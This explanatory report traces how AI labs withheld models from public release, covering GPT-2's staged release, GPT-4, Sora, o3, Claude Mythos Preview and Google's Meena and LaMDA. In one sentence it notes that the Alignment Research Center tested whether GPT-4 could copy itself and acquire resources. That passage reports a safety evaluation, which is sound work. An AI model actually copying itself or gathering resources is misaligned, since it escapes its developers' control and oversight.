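# Past cases of AI labs withholding their strongest models from public release

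## What counts as withholding a model, and how the delay is measured

AI developers sometimes finish or announce a model months before the public can use it. In the best-known early case, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the full version until November. Google held back its conversational models Meena and LaMDA. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, held back the first version of its assistant Claude, and OpenAI later held back GPT-4, the video generator Sora and the reasoning model o3. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to chosen organisations. Most of these are large language models. These programs learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word, and can then write, answer questions and produce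 computer code.

The number of cases depends on the definition of withholding. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its maker at first did not release for public use at all. But the public could not use Sora for most of 2024 either, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before announcing it. A workable definition is that a developer is withholding a model, whatever its motive, for as long as it has finished or announced the model and the public cannot use it. Whether the developer was being cautious or simply wasn't ready is a separate and usually harder question.

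### From training to public use

OpenAI documented GPT-4 unusually well, which makes it a convenient model to follow through the steps. Training began with a long run in which the model learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The end of that main run is completion. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* the company dated it to August 2022. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.)

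At completion, a developer has a base model, which is hard to sell. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-4 said that its base model needed carefully built prompts "to even know that it should answer the questions". Post-training then turns the base model into a usable, better-behaved product. For GPT-4 it relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI added that the model's abilities seemed to come mainly from the first stage, and that post-training did not improve its exam scores. So GPT-4 probably had most of its harmful knowledge at completion, when it was still of little use to customers. The distinction between the two stages is less clear for reasoning models such as o3, which gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main run.

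The next step is red-teaming, in which people try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer can find faults before release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month the model was completed, and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields from chemistry to nuclear risk. Testers reported problems, OpenAI added mitigations, and testing started again. OpenAI concentrated on versions that had already had some post-training, because the experts struggled to get the behaviour they were looking for from the base model, so red-teaming also has to wait a little after completion. Developers often add safety classifiers as well, which are separate AI filters that detect risky requests or answers and block or reroute them.

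A developer may announce the model at any point in this process. It may also grant limited access, which lets chosen testers, partners or customers use the model while the public cannot. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, provided Mythos Preview for defensive security work to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. General release is the date from which any member of the public, or any paying customer, can use the model.

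Some developers also publish open weights, the model's numerical parameters, which anyone can then download and run. OpenAI did this with the full GPT-2 but kept GPT-4 on servers it controlled. A developer can withdraw access to a hosted model. Anthropic, for example, suspended Claude Fable 5 after its June 2026 launch and later restored it. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 in this way once people had copies.

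Two other practices can overlap with this sequence. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and the full model later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the staged release of four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million parameters in February 2019 to 1.5 billion in November. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not outsiders can use it. By the time OpenAI announced GPT-4, it was already using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming.

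### Where to start the clock

GPT-4's delay was zero days measured from its announcement, and between 195 and 225 days measured from its completion, depending on which day in August 2022 training ended. OpenAI announced the model and opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023, the date of a blog post in which the software developer Willison (2023) quoted the announcement.

The second figure better measures how long OpenAI had something the public lacked, but it overstates how long OpenAI chose to wait, because any seller would have had to do some of the same work before launch. OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch. Its announcement credited six months of alignment work with making the model more factual, easier to steer and better at refusing. Those are partly safety gains and partly ordinary product improvements.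 Measuring the voluntary part of the delay would require knowing how quickly a competent but incautious company could have shipped the same model, and no developer has published enough information to determine that.

The withholding interval runs from a model's completion to its general release, or from its announcement if the completion date is unknown. An interval that starts at an announcement is a minimum, because the model had existed for an unknown time before that. GPT-2's 264 days run from announcement and GPT-4's 195 to 225 days run from completion, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

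It also helps to split the time into three intervals:

- **Finished but unannounced.** Outsiders cannot prepare for the model or argue about it, because they don't know it exists. GPT-4 spent its whole delay here.
- **Announced but unavailable.** People know roughly what the model can do and have to take the developer's word for it.
- **Available only to selected users.** Some outsiders can check the claims or put the model to work, usually on terms that the developer sets.

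Outsiders can get access to a model before its developer announces it. Outside experts were testing GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it, and many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic made it public. With GPT-2, the announcement came first. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February, and in a May update the company said it was now sharing the full version with partners in AI and security.

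| Model | Training complete | Announced | Limited access | General release | Withholding interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version) | Unknown | 14 Feb 2019 | Research and security partners, from May 2019 | 5 Nov 2019, open weights | 264 days from announcement |
| Meena | Unknown | Jan 2020 | None known | Never | No end date |
| LaMDA | Unknown | May 2021 | Small groups, from Aug 2022 | Mar 2023, inside the chatbot Bard, by waiting list | About 22 months from announcement |
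| First Claude | Spring 2022 | Mar 2023 | Business partners, for some months before Mar 2023 | 14 Mar 2023, on request | About 9 to 12 months from completion |
| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 | 14 Mar 2023 | Expert testers, recruited from Aug 2022 | 14 Mar 2023, to paying subscribers | 195 to 225 days from completion |
| Sora | Unknown | 15 Feb 2024 | Testers and artists, from Feb 2024 | 9 Dec 2024 | 298 days from announcement |
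| o3 | Unknown | 20 Dec 2024 | Safety testers, by application | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 days from announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown; in internal use from 24 Feb 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | Partner organisations, from some weeks before the announcement | None; the related Fable 5 on 9 Jun 2026 | 63 days from announcement to Fable 5 |

The exact figures are counts of days. GPT-2's delay was 264 days, with 14 left in February after the announcement, 245 from March to October, and 5 in November. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened. Sora's delay was 298 days, with 14 in February (2024 was a leap year), 275 from March to November, and 9 in December. o3's was 117 days, with 11 in December, 90 from January to March, and 16 in April.

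Several of the end dates are less certain than they look in the table. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of public deployment. In *Introducing Claude* (2023), it offered the model "more broadly" on 14 March 2023, but customers still had to request access. Strictly speaking, that was still limited access, but Quora was already offering Claude to users of its Poe app, so mid-March is a reasonable working date. GPT-4's end date is uncertain for similar reasons. Developers who wanted to build on the model had to join a waiting list, and only one partner had access to its ability to read images.

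The released model may also differ from the one the lab first withheld, because a lab can keep training a model for months without changing its name. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, never had access to the version OpenAI deployed, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

Mythos Preview is the hardest case to classify. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the announcement, but this does not show that training had ended. Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which Nolan (2026) described in Fortune as the first widespread release from this more powerful class. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and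 the public version hands most risky requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the arrangement was still in place for that model, which only vetted organisations can use, while the public gets its twin, Fable 5.2. It seems fairest to count 9 June as the end of the delay for Mythos-level ability in general, and to note separately that the public never got the hacking skills.

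### Delays confined to one region

A company can also release a model in the United States but withhold it from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or never released 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

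The delays mostly had little to do with what the models could do. GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, especially data-protection law. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The researchers inferred these causes from public sources and saw delays becoming rarer over time, so Euronews (2026) went well beyond the finding when it reported that data-protection rules were "stalling AI adoption". The delays rarely involved the best model available. In the one such EU case GovAI identified, Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first on a composite capability index, though developers there could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start.

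The intervals above end at a model's first general release in any country, so they exclude regional delays. Once Americans can use a model, rivals can study it, outside researchers can test it and criminals can try to misuse it, so a later release elsewhere is weak evidence of what the developer was holding back. Sora's interval is therefore 298 days, although subscribers in the EU and UK waited longer.

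### What a delay can gain

The length of a delay does not show whether the delay was worthwhile. Five possible benefits come up repeatedly, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The most obvious benefit of a delay is a safer product. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but this compares two different models. Measuring the value of the delay would require comparing GPT-4 at launch with GPT-4 a few months earlier, and the system card's evidence on this is mostly qualitative. OpenAI judged the launch version "significantly safer" than an early one but warned that its mitigations remained brittle.

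A delay can also give other people time to prepare. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the months between GPT-2 releases would let researchers work on countermeasures and let the public learn to distrust more of what it read. This benefit depends on whether people use the time. Software maintainers clearly benefit if they patch a flaw before attackers learn of it, but the public may not benefit from just having longer to read headlines.

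Withholding a model can also lengthen or shorten the developer's lead over its rivals. Without access, competitors cannot copy the model or distil it, which means training a weaker model on its outputs. But the developer earns no public revenue from it, and a rival may get to market first. Some developers have also worried that a release would push others to move faster. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters about this, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration.

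It is harder to document that a company withheld a model to protect its reputation, because companies have little reason to admit they feared embarrassment. The evidence has to come from internal accounts, or from how the company behaved after a competitor took the risk of releasing first. Withholding a model can also be good publicity, and that possible motive deserves the same scrutiny.

Lastly, a delay gives a company time to find computing capacity. Serving a large model to millions of people takes many chips, and a company without enough of them must ration access regardless of its views on safety. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" when it launched GPT-4, so it gave developers access gradually. Anthropic cited both safety and demand in a June 2026 announcement. It put safeguards on Fable 5 because of the model's capabilities, and staged the rollout to subscribers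 because it could not predict demand.

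## GPT-2 and release in stages, 2019

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had rated well. In its February announcement, OpenAI reported that the model could continue an arbitrary opening in a similar style for a page or more. It also set records on several language tests without task-specific training. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 63%, against a previous best of 59%.

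GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and on technical topics it could do much worse. Even so, Jeremy Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), the day after the announcement, that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. Howard had helped develop some of the methods behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for a while.

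### The feared misuses

OpenAI named four main misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People were already doing all of these things, but OpenAI worried that a program able to write passable text would make them much cheaper. The Gradient's 2019 essay *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision and argued that GPT-2's mistakes were little reassurance. Fake news had never needed to be consistent or convincing, because it only had to repeat roughly what the headline claimed.

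OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version of GPT-2, with a technical paper and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected some researchers to be able to reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

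The announcement did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", although The Decoder's 2026 retrospective, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, attributes those words to OpenAI. The difference affects how to judge the outcome, because a few months of useful discussion would have been enough to meet OpenAI's stated aim. If OpenAI had instead promised to keep a dangerous model out of circulation, a single public copy would have meant failure.

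### From a refusal to a timetable

In February OpenAI did not say that it would ever release the full model. It promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in its May update. When it released the full model in November, it said it was completing its "original staged release plan", but that plan dated from May.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published with it |
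|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report and a stronger detector |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and those figures still turn up in early articles.)

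Smaller models wrote worse text, so OpenAI used each release partly as a trial, watching what people did with one model before deciding about a larger one. Before releasing the 355-million-parameter version in May, it considered how easily each size produced coherent text, how much human help the model needed, how people were already using it, and how soon someone else would publish an equivalent. It judged this version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train something similar.

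A staged release works best as a test of danger if the danger grows gradually with model size. If automated propaganda only becomes worthwhile above some level of quality, the smaller models will look safe until one is released that crosses it. The other aim of staging, giving people time to prepare, doesn't depend on small models showing how dangerous the large one will be. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, lists testing for bias as one use of that time.

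### Lending out the unreleased model

OpenAI gave four research groups the full model while withholding it from the public. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether tools for detecting GPT-2's text still worked after the model was retrained on a specialist subject.

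The groups signed agreements with OpenAI. According to Solaiman and colleagues, they could use the model only for internal research, could not pass it on or earn money from it, and had to report back to OpenAI. They also had to show OpenAI any paper before publishing it. OpenAI published a template of the agreement so that other developers could make similar ones.

This gave outsiders a way to check OpenAI's claims, but OpenAI chose the outsiders and could decide what to do with their findings. The Stanford report later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access, partly because auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. GPT-2's partners showed no obvious sign of this fear, since they did produce unflattering results, but with only four groups it would be hard to tell.

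### Would people believe it?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether they found news articles credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. OpenAI noted that a person had generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically selected some to show readers, to imitate a contemporary disinformation operation. The 72% figure therefore reflects GPT-2's output after human selection. This is a sensible test of what a propagandist with staff could do, but it doesn't show that the model could run a campaign unattended.

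OpenAI said that findings like these made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. It announced the findings in the same post as the release of the 774-million-parameter version.

For the final release, the Cornell researchers had people rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version, and 6.91 for the full model. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI said this small second gain made it more inclined to publish the full model.

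This was a reasonable way to think about the last stage. The 774-million-parameter version was already public, so the decision depended on how much *additional* harm the full model could do. But with the same reasoning, a lab could justify each release by pointing to the previous one, even if the total increase in potential harm since February was large. Credibility is also only part of the risk. A larger model may produce usable text more often, which saves a propagandist time even if readers find its best samples no more convincing.

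### Could anyone detect it?

If software could reliably spot GPT-2's writing, social media companies could filter it out, and the full model would be much less worrying. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model size and generation setting, so outside researchers could build detectors without having the full model.

In early detection tests, Solaiman and colleagues reported that a simple classifier based on word frequencies correctly sorted 88% of texts when the synthetic ones came from the smallest model, but only 74% when they came from the largest. Those figures are for text sampled from all possible next words. When the researchers limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step, accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%. Someone trying to avoid detection could generate text without that limit.

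In August OpenAI estimated that machine-learning detectors were generally accurate in the low to mid 90s percent range, and less accurate once someone retrained the language model. It thought a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because synthetic text is likely to be rare. If 1 article in 100 is synthetic and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, then in a batch of 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote. Only about one in six flagged articles would be synthetic. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten would be.

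OpenAI's November detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model. The company said this was too low to rely on the detector alone, and that people would also need to use human judgment and information about where a text came from. It published the detector to help researchers, while acknowledging that this would also help people who wanted to evade it.

### Could extremists use it?

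The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, specialised collection of text. They made versions for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism, and showed that each could produce synthetic propaganda for its ideology. Detectors were poor at identifying the output, but they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

The result showed that it was technically possible for extremist groups to generate propaganda with GPT-2, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone or that these groups had been short of it. OpenAI listed the result among its November findings and still released the full model, so it evidently did not consider feasibility alone a reason to keep waiting.

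### Why OpenAI stopped withholding it

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size version. The chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, put the weights of their replica of the full-size model online. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted the code of another text generator, Grover, and collected training text from Reddit links much as OpenAI had done. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 at predicting text on most of the datasets they tried.

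Howard had come close to this figure in February. He estimated from GPT-2's size and the price of rented chips that a month-long training run would cost around $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. He expected replication to take at least a couple of months. OpenAI's delay could therefore keep the model from hobbyists and small research groups for a while, but not from a government that wanted it.

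MIT Technology Review reported on the Brown model on 29 August, 68 days before OpenAI released its own. Anyone could therefore download a similar model for at least the last quarter of the 264 days that OpenAI withheld its version. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures and vulnerabilities, concludes that a skilled attacker with enough computing power could also have rebuilt GPT-2 before defenders were ready.

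The delay may still have influenced other groups. For about six months, several had a version of GPT-2 and none published it at full size. Some were deliberately following OpenAI's example. Others may have been keeping commercial work private, since OpenAI mentioned that its conversations with these groups involved proprietary systems. Nobody has shown how much of the restraint was due to OpenAI.

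In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. By then the last stage was probably more useful as a demonstration than as a precaution.

### No strong evidence of misuse

OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know about every threat.

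The strength of this finding depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Solaiman and colleagues relied heavily on monitoring public forums, where amateurs might boast or ask for help. A government disinformation unit would have little reason to do either. The detection studies gave another reason for doubt, because a company that cannot reliably recognise synthetic text will miss much of it.

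Finding no misuse of GPT-2 is only weak evidence of safety. To use invented numbers, suppose OpenAI initially thought there was a 20% chance that someone was running a serious campaign with GPT-2, and that its monitoring had a 30% chance of catching such a campaign. Finding nothing should then lower its estimate from 20% to about 15%.

For most of the period, the finding also didn't cover the full model, which OpenAI had withheld because it expected that version to be easier to misuse. Until late August the public had only the smaller versions. OpenAI would have seen no misuse whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary.

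The years after November 2019 are better evidence of how dangerous GPT-2 was, because anyone could then use the full model. The Decoder concludes that the feared harms never happened, probably in part because alternatives were already available. GPT-2 itself seems not to have been very dangerous. It is less clear whether OpenAI should have known this in February 2019.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time and later a co-founder of Anthropic, returned to the decision in a 2024 essay. In passages quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. He thought this was a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

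OpenAI has since become more dismissive of its caution over GPT-2. In a March 2025 statement of its safety philosophy, the company described that caution as "disproportionate" to the model's apparent power and attributed it to an old belief that highly capable AI would arrive in a single jump. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage argued that the 2019 release had already followed the gradual approach that OpenAI now said it favoured. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warned against concluding that OpenAI had been foolish without working out exactly what the mistake was.

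The documents from 2019 partly support both sides. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing ordinary, near-term misuse and did not mention a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which supports Brundage. But Clark told a reporter that August that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" before it built human-level AI, and that OpenAI was creating one. So GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal, as the company later said.

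OpenAI's view of the underlying risk also changed. By April 2025, it no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its safety framework, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). That was a decision about priorities and doesn't prove that the 2019 worry was baseless.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

The claim that AI companies withhold models as a form of marketing goes back to the first days after the GPT-2 announcement. Howard wrote that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be keeping it secret to generate hype. VentureBeat reported in August that critics were calling the decision a publicity stunt, and noted that OpenAI had changed its non-profit status in March and recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft. The same suspicion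 returned in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

The announcement brought OpenAI publicity. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) said the company had "catapulted itself into the public eye". But this is weak evidence that OpenAI sought the attention. Almost a year earlier, it had written in its charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and after the announcement it arranged months of outside research that a publicity stunt would not have needed. No internal document has settled whether OpenAI was motivated by safety or publicity, and it could easily have been both.

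Howard rejected the academics' first complaint. He agreed that GPT-2 contained no great technical advance, but argued that showing something is possible is often the hardest part of developing a technology, and that the public cares more about effects than methods. He also compared a sudden release to a "zero-day" in computer security, where details of a flaw become public before anyone has had time to fix it. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the full model.

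### Researchers without the model

A more practical objection was that OpenAI had shut out the people best placed to study GPT-2. AI researchers normally publish their code and models so that others can check the results and build on them. Shevlane's Oxford thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, describes this as a routine expectation and finds that attempts to restrict sharing met resistance. The 2019 newsletter item *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that OpenAI's decision had annoyed many researchers, who lacked the code and training details they needed to replicate the results.

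Howard thought the restriction might hinder the wrong people. An academic or a small organisation might not have $100,000 to spend on copying GPT-2, but a foreign government trying to swing an election would. Cohen, one of the two Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. He argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying the text they produced.

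OpenAI's results weaken Cohen's argument somewhat. OpenAI built its 95% detector from RoBERTa, a different language model, and trained it on samples of GPT-2's writing. It had published such samples since May, so outsiders already had much of what they needed to build detectors. The objection is stronger for other kinds of research, because samples are little use to someone who wants to retrain the full model, as the Middlebury group did, or study how it works inside.

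Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that releasing the model in stages was not particularly useful for GPT-2, because others could replicate it so easily, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt at a gradual process but questioned whether it had needed so much fanfare.

### Who copied it, and why it lapsed

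Etzioni's institute was one of the first to follow OpenAI. In May 2019, it and the University of Washington announced Grover, a generator of fake news articles. The researchers held back the larger versions while they studied how to detect the output. That month, the software company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model with its conversational demo. In August, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter variant of its text generator HAIM, explaining that this matched the size of the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

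Staged release was fragile because it needed most of the capable groups to cooperate. AI21 set its limit by what others had already published, so any one developer that released a larger model could have raised the limit for everyone. By August, the Brown students had openly declined to cooperate.

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API, an online service that takes customers' text and returns the model's replies. This removed much of the reason for staged release, which made most sense for weights that OpenAI could not recall once released. It could now offer its largest version immediately, admit customers gradually, monitor their use and cut off anyone who abused it.

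Other companies also mostly gave up withholding models, according to The Decoder, and instead released them after testing them and adding safeguards. Some developers still planned to publish weights after a period of hosted access, but they had to keep the weights secure in the meantime. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the image generator Stable Diffusion began this way in 2022 and that its weights leaked 12 days later.

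The API was less useful to the academics who had complained in 2019. They could now send questions to OpenAI's largest model but still could not download it, and this time OpenAI had no timetable for letting them.

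## Google's refusal to launch Meena and LaMDA, 2020 to 2023

Nearly three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google had a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. It published papers about the technology and demonstrated it on stage, but the public could not try it until August 2022. OpenAI had given four outside groups access to the unreleased GPT-2 and then published it within nine months. Google turned down requests to do anything similar and set no release date.

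Meena began as a side project around 2018, according to Business Insider's *Two Google engineers built a ChatGPT-like AI chatbot years ago* (2023). Daniel De Freitas, an engineer working on YouTube, wanted to build a chatbot that imitated human conversation better than any before it. Much of the evidence about what happened next comes from a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. De Freitas and his colleagues worked on Meena for years without telling outsiders. Some Google employees were already nervous about chatbots because Microsoft had to withdraw its own, Tay, in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler.

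### How good was Meena?

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) introduced Meena in January 2020. Adiwardana is De Freitas, cited here under another part of his surname. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

The researchers paid people to chat with Meena and judge each reply. The judges first decided whether the reply made sense, and then whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", then "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost any remark. The second question mattered because a dummy program that only replied "I don't know" or "ok" scored 70% for making sense. On the average of the two measures, Meena scored 79%, people 86%, and the best of the older chatbots 56%.

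Neither question was about safety. The researchers also ran this version of Meena with an extra filter that removed potentially sensitive or toxic replies, so the 79% doesn't show how the model would have behaved without that filter.

Google explained its release decision in a blog post rather than in the body of the paper. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google was not offering an outside research demo because safety and bias were difficult to deal with. They added that Google might share the trained model with researchers "in the coming months", but it never did.

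### LaMDA before and after fine-tuning

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, then joined the project. The team trained the chatbot on more data with more computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations at the company's annual conference, in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google said in its *LaMDA* announcement that its highest priority was to minimise risks such as bias, hateful speech and misleading information, but gave no release date.

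The technical paper followed in January 2022, after De Freitas and Shazeer had left the company. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a model with up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. It compared the pre-trained model with a version fine-tuned on human ratings and corrections.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that made sense | 80.2% | 92.3% |
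| Replies specific to the conversation | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting replies | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Quality (average of the three rows above) | 48.6% | 65.7% |
| Safety | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Factual grounding | 57.9% | 73.2% |

The safety score is the share of replies that broke none of Google's rules against content such as slurs, violence and unfair bias. The test used conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. Factual grounding is the share of replies with claims about the world whose claims were supported by a known source.

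To improve safety, the researchers trained LaMDA to rate its own draft replies as human judges would. It wrote several drafts, discarded any with a low safety rating, and sent the best of the rest. To improve factual grounding, they trained it to check a draft with a search tool and rewrite it. In one example, LaMDA drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, though his career was largely over before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced the claim with a mention of her interest in Japanese flower arranging.

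Making the model bigger improved safety much less than fine-tuning did. Without fine-tuning, the largest version scored 88.0% and a version with 2 billion parameters scored 84.8%. Fine-tuning raised the small version's score to 93.8%. It also took little computing, with the largest model needing 36 hours on 64 chips, compared with almost 58 days on 1,024 chips for the main training run. Collecting the human ratings was slow and expensive, but computing alone cannot explain a delay of years.

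The fine-tuned model still broke the safety rules in 4.8% of replies on a deliberately difficult test, and more than a quarter of its factual replies had no support from any known source. Thoppilan and colleagues found it far behind human performance on both measures. They called the work a recipe for eventually building products and said that this was not LaMDA's final version. In *LaMDA*, a blog post from the same month, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) described the safety measure itself as "very early work".

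Even a much lower failure rate would have been a problem for a company of Google's size. More than 500 million people used its voice helper, Google Assistant, every month. If each had received one reply a month from LaMDA, and 1 in 10,000 of those replies had been harmful, LaMDA would have given 50,000 harmful replies a month. This doesn't settle whether Google was right to wait, because people also find false and harmful material through ordinary search. Google would have needed to compare its chatbots with search, and neither paper did.

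### Three requests, and the reasons for refusing them

De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to build it into Assistant, and to put a public demo online. Executives repeatedly refused, according to the people who spoke to the Journal. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but the executives would not approve a public demo.

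The best-supported reason is that the chatbot failed Google's safety and fairness standards. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020, told the Journal on the record that the Meena team had wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. He said Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles, which Google had adopted in 2018 after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. Unnamed sources gave the same reason for at least one of the times Google refused De Freitas and Shazeer.

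In 2023, a Google spokesman gave a vaguer explanation, saying that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for "various reasons" over the years. He also said that a research prototype was far from a product that people could safely use every day. The 2020 blog post about Meena is still the clearest statement Google made at the time of a decision not to launch.

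The Journal's unnamed sources also said that earlier controversies had left executives worried that a public demo might hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising business, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, later cited the risk to Google's reputation to staff as a reason for holding back.

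The worry about advertising could refer to two risks. A chatbot that made embarrassing mistakes might make search users trust Google less. A good chatbot might be worse for revenue, because people who got a direct answer would have less reason to look at a page of links and adverts. Android Authority, summarising a New York Times report, said that a Google chatbot could "cannibalize" the advertising business in this second way. Google clearly had this incentive to delay, but no named executive in these reports gave it as a reason.

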